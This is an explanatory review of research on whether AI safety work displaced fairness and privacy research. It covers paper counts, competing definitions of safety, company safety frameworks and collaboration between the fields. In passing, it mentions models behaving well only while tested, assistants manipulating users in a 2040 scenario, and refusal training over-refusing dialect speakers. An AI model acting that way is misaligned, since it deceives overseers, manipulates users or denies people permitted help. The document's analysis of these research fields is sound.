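The largest count is in *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, who works at Data & Society. They collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics, including FAccT. The ethics conferences accepted only 2.5% of the papers.

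A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or other. A related model then checked the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side topic. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The table shows the first and last years, with shares calculated from the totals.

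| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Neither | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Most of the growth in safety papers came late, with 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics. The number of ethics papers also grew, nearly quadrupling while the conferences nearly tripled in size. If ethics had only kept pace with the conferences, there would have been about 923 ethics papers in 2025, 290 fewer than there were. Over the whole period, both fields gained share from papers about neither.

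Ethics did less well at the seven machine learning and language conferences, where its share fell to 4.2% in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. The ethics share seems to have risen for several years and then dropped by about a percentage point as safety grew rapidly. Silva and Oduro plot this decline without stating the figure it started from, but their breakdown of where ethics papers appeared implies an average of roughly 3% for 2020–22 and 5% for 2023–24. The ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers must have appeared at the other seven, which gives a share there of between 2.6% and 4.7% for that year.

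This late drop is the part of the data that best fits the claim that safety papers crowded out fairness and privacy papers. But the number of ethics papers at these conferences doesn't seem to have fallen. It was 836 in 2025, up from an average of roughly 600 a year in 2023 and 2024. We can't tell from these counts whether the 2025 number would have been higher without the safety boom.

"Ethics" also covers subjects such as misinformation, copyright, regulation and audits. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 1,778 were on fairness and discrimination and 949 were on privacy. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, and privacy near 22%. At those shares, fairness papers would have grown from about 130 in 2020 to about 490 in 2025, and privacy papers from about 70 to about 270, so growth elsewhere in ethics did not hide a decline in either.

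Other counts are less encouraging for fairness. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gathered 692 papers on AI bias from several research databases and checked their relevance by hand. It included 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. Output nearly stopped growing just as safety surged, as we would expect if safety were absorbing new researchers. But the collection is far from complete, because Silva and Oduro found more than twice as many fairness papers at ten conferences alone. *Whose fairness?* also added papers by following citations, which tends to favour older work.

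*Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. That category combines fairness and privacy with safety, so the increase can't show whether safety papers crowded out the others.

### What counts as a safety paper

Silva and Oduro chose the narrow sense of safety, although they also counted general research on how models work as safety. Under their rules, most work on privacy and social bias counts as ethics, even when it is about a language model.

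Some of these rules make the safety category grow even when researchers' interests stay the same. An attack that fools an image classifier counts as reliability, but an attack on a language model counts as safety, so someone who studied attacks in both 2020 and 2025 could have moved from reliability to safety just by switching to newer models. Training a model with differential privacy counts as ethics, while extracting memorised data from a large language model counts as safety. A privacy researcher who moved between these projects would be counted under safety while still working on leaks of personal data.

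The definition of safety has a large effect on the results. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition, on 4,317 papers that both teams had classified. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label. But of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Research on robustness was already common in 2020, so under the broader definition safety would probably have started much higher and grown less dramatically.

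Few of the safety papers are about the scenarios critics usually have in mind. Only 28, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of an untrustworthy system, while 72% are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If safety research did crowd out fairness research at these conferences, it was mostly research on how language models work and how to attack or constrain them. Some of these researchers may have chosen their subject because they feared extinction, but a count of papers by subject doesn't measure motives.

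Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having a second language model, from a different developer, label samples of the papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough for the paper to count, but kappa was only 0.46, partly because most papers passed this test and the models would often have agreed by chance.

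One of the two authors then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's own model 73% of the time. In the first screening, the author sided with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept papers it should have dropped, which the second reading was meant to catch. Nobody looked for papers that both models had misjudged in the same way. Errors like these make the yearly counts uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain a 38-fold increase.

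### Harm to people

In *Whose Safety?*, safety and ethics papers differ most sharply in how often their abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 (11%) did so, compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics papers (78%). The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew, but it varied by topic, from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the small number of papers on audits.

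Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so most ethics papers should mention such harms. They also didn't count a reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people, so a paper on preventing a model from helping to build a weapon might not qualify. The 11% is good evidence that safety researchers rarely write about who is affected by today's systems, but weaker evidence that they don't care, because an abstract has room for only a few sentences.

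Silva and Oduro are open about their commitments. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and both authors argue that safety is impossible while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as though he were all of humanity. To test this view, they set out three expectations and stated which results would contradict each. One expectation was that research on race would not rise alongside safety research at the machine learning and language conferences.

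Silva and Oduro judged that all three expectations held. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee that research on race will count as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others reported that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English, but even these papers presented the problem as one of ethics.

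This is strong evidence that safety researchers rarely study race, but not that they displaced the people who do. The number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020, before the safety boom, to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers.

### Who writes with whom

Crowding out would be more plausible if the two fields shared researchers, but Roytburg and Miller report two figures that seem to conflict on whether they do. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

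In a network of those 4,564 authors, where a link joins two people who have written a paper together, 83.1% of links stay within one field. If the labels were random, only about half would, so the separation is real. The network must include some authors who have used both safety and ethics terms, although Roytburg and Miller describe its links as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". A paper's terms count for all its authors, so someone who had only ever used safety terms couldn't have written a paper with someone who had only ever used ethics terms. If the network contained only exclusive authors, 100% of links would stay within one field.

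Roytburg and Miller must therefore have placed the mixed authors on one side or the other. Their separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) fit this exactly. Those percentages imply 2.77 links among safety authors and 2.14 among ethics authors for every link between the two sides, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, are within one side.

Both results can then be true. Someone with nine fairness papers and one on red-teaming has used both vocabularies, but would presumably count as an ethics author in the network. If nearly all of that person's co-authors are also fairness researchers, nearly all the links are between ethics authors. A researcher can also count as mixed fairly easily, because the safety keyword list includes "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", which a fairness researcher might use when describing an experiment.

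The abstract of *Mind the Gap* also attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect most of this network whatever the labels are, so the concentration is very weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

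Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a better sign of distance between the fields. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another as well as to safety researchers.

None of these measures can detect displacement. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other's work while both fields grow. And a fairness researcher who switched to alignment in 2023 would appear in the data as a mixed author, just like someone who works on both. Critics would call that switch a loss to fairness research, but the data would show it as a connection between the fields.

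### What companies publish

Companies employ many of the best-known researchers in both fields, and their priorities could differ from those of universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from language models, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, broadly defined, and sorted them into eight categories. They divided credit for joint papers according to how many authors each institution had.

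They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while their attention to bias declined. They also wrote that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is too strong, because their chart gives no number for categories with fewer than ten papers, so a company could have published several papers on bias without the chart showing a count. In the collection that Shrestha and colleagues assembled, Google also had the largest share of authorship among leading institutions in general fairness research, at 18.6%. Its share of first authors, who usually lead a project, was 9.6%. Those figures cover more than a decade and don't show whether Google's role has shrunk.

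Some of the decline may reflect a change in how papers are labeled. Strauss and colleagues assigned each paper to only one category and defined alignment to include making systems helpful and harmless, so a paper on training a chatbot to avoid stereotypes could have been counted under either alignment or bias. Strauss and colleagues also noticed that company researchers increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be settled before release, rather than as a statistical problem in a system people are using.

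Universities devoted only a slightly larger share of their papers than companies did to harms in actual use. A keyword search for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion matched 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. The gap was proportionally wider for misinformation, with about 53 academic papers (1.5%) and 8 company papers (0.5%) after adjusting for authorship.

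Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk. Their counts can't separate the two, but there is some reason to think commerce matters more. Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems, designing systems to be safe from the start, or deliberately building misaligned models to study them. People worried about losing control of AI would want all three, but Delaney didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on them. If companies neglect safety research they have little incentive to do, they could neglect research on bias for the same reason, even if they had no concern about extinction.

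Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies do internally. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) found that developers of leading models rarely published results on BBQ, a standard test for social bias, or on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge. Stanford HAI cautioned that this doesn't mean developers ignore these problems, since they run their own tests but seldom disclose them in a comparable form.

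### Following researchers instead of papers

To test displacement directly, we would need to follow the same researchers over time. We could start with everyone who had published on fairness or privacy by 2020, before most of the large safety funding calls, and record their papers, grants and jobs each year. We would have to read the papers, because titles can mislead. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth put "alignment" in a title and still wrote about groups that a model serves badly. We could then separate researchers who dropped fairness from those who added alignment to it and those who kept the same problem but changed its name. All three groups add to the number of safety papers in a conference count.

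The study would also need a comparison group. Aaron Roth began changing subjects well before the alignment grants, so comparing his papers before and after a grant could wrongly attribute to the grant a change that was already under way. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would make a fairer comparison. The UK AI Security Institute turned down 41 of the teams it had shortlisted for its Alignment Project, and those teams had been just as willing to work on alignment as the ones it funded. If funded teams with a background in fairness or privacy then published less on those subjects than similar teams among the 41, the grants would be a likely cause. One programme may have too few such teams, but several funders could pool their records and let outside researchers use them in confidence.

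Even if the study clearly showed researchers leaving fairness work, that wouldn't show that the field had lost anything, because universities might replace them with other fairness researchers. The study would therefore have to track academic posts as well as people. It would also miss students who started a doctorate on alignment in 2024 but would have chosen fairness in 2019, because they have no earlier papers to compare. For students, applications to doctoral programmes would be a better source, since applicants usually describe what they hope to study.

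Conference records could be more useful if they included rejected papers. If fairness researchers submitted as many papers as before but reviewers accepted fewer as safety submissions increased, safety papers would be crowding out fairness papers during review. If fairness researchers submitted fewer papers, the cause would come before review, in funding, hiring or their choice of subject.

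## Can one definition of safety cover both kinds of work?

Counts of safety papers vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what safety means. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* for a simple definition that would end most of these disputes. They count a project as AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Most fairness and privacy research would then already be safety research, even if the researchers don't call it that.

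### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Their example is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

They judge a definition of safety by whether it explains what the field's existing topics have in common and helps people reduce the harm that AI causes.

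Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and isn't tied to harms of any particular size. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material, and researchers use much the same techniques against both. A definition limited to future catastrophes would therefore split single research topics in two. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as many proposals for regulation.

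Their practical argument is that defining safety as preventing catastrophe leads to gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiments on a current model, but only one adds a paragraph on how the results might apply to more powerful systems. Under that definition, only that team has done safety research, and researchers who already accept the definition are the most likely to write such a paragraph. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers who study either kind of harm to publish in the same places, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also ask safety funders to consider work that doesn't mention catastrophe.

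The definition still excludes some of what FAccT publishes. For example, a bank's explanation of why it refused someone a loan may help that person challenge the decision without making the next decision less harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also exclude much research on power and legitimacy, and they note a continuing debate over whether fairness can be treated as harm reduction. Chen asks whether a company should be watching its workers at all, which is largely a question of legitimacy, so the definition would exclude it too.

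### Severity, method and money

One worry about defining AI safety broadly is that the field would give less priority to preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

A shared definition of safety would not resolve the hardest part of the disagreement. Suppose one project will certainly prevent 1,000 wrongful loan refusals, and another will reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the second project saves eight lives on average. If the reduction is one in a million, it saves 8,000. A grant panel has no experiment to determine which figure is right.

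The practical argument is also partly circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities and assume that the one with the broad definition ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, so it is bound to do better than one that rules some projects out. Real reviewers have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and specialists in one kind of harm may guess better than a panel that has to compare all kinds.

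Researchers may disagree less about severity than the public arguments suggest. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people about four scenarios, participants rated biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks than the other two. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave similar ratings. But most participants had attended a conference meant for both communities, so they were probably more open to each other's concerns than most researchers are.

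A second objection is that the two kinds of work need different evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "AI safety" broadly but treats alignment as a distinct part of it. Most AI researchers show what a system can do, usually on average, but alignment researchers have to show what it can't be made to do, even in the worst case. They also have to account for the possibility that the system might behave well only because it is being tested.

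Detecting a disparity between groups can take far less data than showing that a failure is very rare. If a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, a couple of hundred applications would be good evidence of the gap. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million independent uses, a tester would have to observe about three million uses without seeing it. If the failure would be catastrophic, even one occurrence during testing would be unacceptable.

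Differential privacy, however, doesn't fit this division because its guarantee is already a worst-case limit. In this respect, it is closer to what Navaie wants from alignment research than to an ordinary fairness audit. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited independent verification of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie classified all the papers alone, but the results suggest that most alignment researchers don't yet use the special method themselves.

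A broad label also makes it easier for a research group to claim safety funding without changing its work. This is legitimate under the broad definition, because research that prevents harm was safety research before any funder called it that. It becomes a problem when the funder or the public meant something narrower by "safety". A government's total for "AI safety" spending could badly mislead someone worried about loss of control if most of the money went to audits for bias.

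Funders can avoid this by stating what they fund, without narrowing the definition of the whole field. The UK AI Security Institute describes the dangerous actions it wants to prevent, so applicants can tell what its money is for. Similarly, a malaria charity funds one part of medicine without claiming that the rest isn't medicine.

### What a narrow definition includes

Even a strict focus on extinction doesn't necessarily exclude fairness research. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch rated ten fields, including fairness, by how much new work in them would help prevent risks comparable to human extinction. He was one of the safety researchers who later signed the 2023 FAccT statement.

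| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 |
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Computational social choice (how algorithms can combine many people's wishes) | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 |
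| Learning people's preferences | 1 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 |

Critch's reasoning was mostly political. Legislators seldom impose a requirement that companies can dismiss as technically impossible, and companies lose that excuse once researchers have shown how to meet the requirement. Critch called such requirements "governance demands", and his examples ranged from "AI technology should be fair" to "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". By meeting the demand for fairness, researchers help establish that the public can make demands of AI developers at all.

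Fairness research also deals with many people affected by one system, while alignment research usually considers one system and one user. Critch thought the alignment approach was inadequate for a world where many people and many AI systems interact.

Critch gave preference learning a score of 1 because companies already had commercial reasons to find out what their customers want. He argued that progress would mainly help them release powerful products sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He made the same criticism of alignment research in general. The usual reply is that developers who can control a system's goals are less likely to release one that pursues something nobody wants. That seems a fairly direct contribution to preventing extinction, so such a low score is hard to defend unless companies would solve the problem anyway.

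Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", and they are now six years old. He also noted that most fairness researchers had not been thinking about existential safety, and he hoped more people who were would enter the field. The scores are still a useful check on consistency. John Duchi's alignment project is about learning people's preferences, an area Critch rated 1, while the projects NSF and Amazon funded from 2019 were in an area he rated 6. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's paper on preferences within groups belongs to both areas. Someone who cared only about extinction and accepted Critch's reasoning would define safety work very differently from most safety funders.

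Critch called this narrower subject "existential safety" rather than "AI safety", because in ordinary English "safety" also covers the safety of a self-driving car.

### How ordinary harms could add up

Critch valued fairness research for its effect on politics, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves build up into an existential catastrophe.

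Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligent system abruptly takes over or kills everyone, a "decisive" risk. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the institutions that people rely on to recover from trouble, until an event that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission does little by itself.

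The argument depends on connections between systems. A country might cope with a large power cut if people trust official announcements and have savings. If fake recordings have already destroyed that trust and many people have lost their jobs to automation, the same power cut could lead to riots. The riots could then prompt heavier surveillance, which would reduce trust further.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI assistants manipulate their users, and criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these developments requires a superintelligence with goals of its own.

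Privacy fits the story well because surveillance and stolen personal data are two of its main threats. Fairness fits less well because Kasirzadeh lists discrimination among AI's social risks but doesn't make it a main threat in the story, and notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A fairness researcher who wanted to use this argument would have to explain how biased lending or hiring weakens a society as a whole. One possible explanation is that people who are repeatedly treated unfairly have less reason to trust institutions.

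The story is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse might happen, not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to find the threshold beyond which a society can't recover. Some of the threats in the story are also far from everyday harms, such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on national infrastructure, which researchers who work on safety in the narrow sense already study. If those threats caused most of the damage, the case for counting everyday harms as existential would be weaker.

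### Who sets the terms

In "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite them as earlier supporters of a broader field. But a broader definition doesn't answer the question in their title, because the same companies and donors could control a field that covers every kind of harm and still decide which harms come first.

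Official reports have some influence over how safety is defined. The International AI Safety Report is a review of AI risks written for governments. According to Bo and colleagues, its 2025 edition called for better records of the harm that deepfakes cause and for experiments on how AI manipulates people. Both are harms to people from systems already in use. Silva and Oduro cite the 2026 edition as one of their sources for a definition centred on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That definition describes the centre of the field and doesn't imply that the report ignores other risks, but governments that use the report to set priorities will probably consider the central risks first.

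Companies' safety frameworks have more immediate consequences, because they commit developers to act, but most have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro describe two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

Silva and Oduro blame the omission on the safety movement's idea of what counts as a catastrophe, and point out that companies design the frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. The frameworks' format probably contributes too. Under most of them, companies check whether a model has become capable of something new, such as helping a novice make a weapon. But a model doesn't need to be very capable to discriminate, and whether it does may depend on who uses it and for what. Companies may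 also regard discrimination as a matter for existing law.

A developer could still set a threshold for discrimination, such as by promising a review whenever a model's scores for equally qualified job applicants differed between racial groups by more than a fixed amount. At least one company, NVIDIA, thought discrimination belonged in such a document. Silva and Oduro add that the frameworks also affect research, because they influence which tests developers build, and those tests influence what researchers can get funded and published.

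### Four ways of handling the divide

Scott Aaronson went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. According to Häggström, Aaronson had thought until a few months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which researchers deal with this tension:

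- confrontation, in which they try to discredit the other side
- disengagement, in which they avoid the dispute, often by saying that they only want to do technical work
- coexistence, in which they share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas
- critical bridging, in which they state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging but see some value in confrontation, which can expose hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts, provided the critics have studied what they criticise. Coexistence is more comfortable, but both fields may overlook problems that involve them both. For example, if one team handles fairness and another handles alignment, both may fail to check whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse more requests from speakers of a particular dialect.

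To find problems that ethics and safety researchers could share, one team collected 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and another ethics conference, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from publications by laboratories and individual researchers. One team member read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

Researchers found seven areas of risk that both fields study: systems nobody can interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data, changes between training and use, and malicious use. The fields' remedies overlapped in at least five areas, including learning human values, defending models against attack, and explaining their decisions. Both fields also published papers on differential privacy and machine unlearning.

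Privacy and safety researchers sometimes share a topic but work on different problems. For example, they use the word "unlearning" for different tasks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report similar differences between ethics and safety research. Ethics researchers often want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Studies that involve affected people in a system's design are common in ethics and almost absent from safety. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of language models, but the ethics researchers in this collection did not.

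The method may overstate the overlap between safety and ethics research, because broad categories such as "lack of interpretability" can make two papers look closer than they are. It may also understate the overlap, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", where they might have found the most. They also found that the wording of the abstracts had become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics papers. They warned that some of the recent convergence may come from researchers using AI tools that make everyone's writing more alike.

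### Attempts to work together

"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts much slower change. In November 2025, the two teams published a joint statement agreeing, among other things, that alignment is unsolved and that AI companies should be more transparent. This is bridging in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sense, because both sides kept their main disagreement and still found policies they could support. But their disagreement is about how fast AI will change the world, and a joint statement on whether discrimination belongs in a safety framework would be a harder test of bridging.

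The Black in AI Safety and Ethics fellowship has both fields in its name, and Silva's work there shows that one paper can confront safety researchers and still help connect the two fields. Silva and Oduro say it is "not an accident" that safety researchers leave out anti-Blackness, and attribute this partly to the safety movement's roots in eugenics. That claim is unlikely to encourage safety researchers to collaborate. But Silva and Oduro also criticise AI ethics for sometimes treating real harms as abstract puzzles with universal answers, and a safety researcher who rejected their historical account could still use their data.

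The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the most direct attempt to bring the two communities together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as an example of bridging. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through its 2026 conference. The experts they interviewed liked having a shared venue but thought it still leaned towards safety, and one said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said the attempts at bridging were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". These are individual opinions, but they describe something closer to coexistence than integration.

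Interviewees thought the two communities' goals were compatible, and few of the difficulties they described were about the definition of safety. They had more trouble finding the right people to work with. One, who works on normative questions, wanted to collaborate with specialists in human-centred AI but found it hard to meet them. In the survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers.

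Collaborators also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. One technical researcher thought qualitative results might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues were too obsessed with scale to see what they might learn from careful interviews with ten people. Concerns about prestige made the disagreement worse. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research" and think less of her as a theorist.

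One interviewee suggested that research on how people use computers might appeal more to safety researchers if its authors used different terms and motivations. That could attract more readers to a good study, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to judge it. Bo and colleagues recommend joint supervision of students and funded placements in other groups, which would teach that skill. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a technical study to make it look better grounded than it is.
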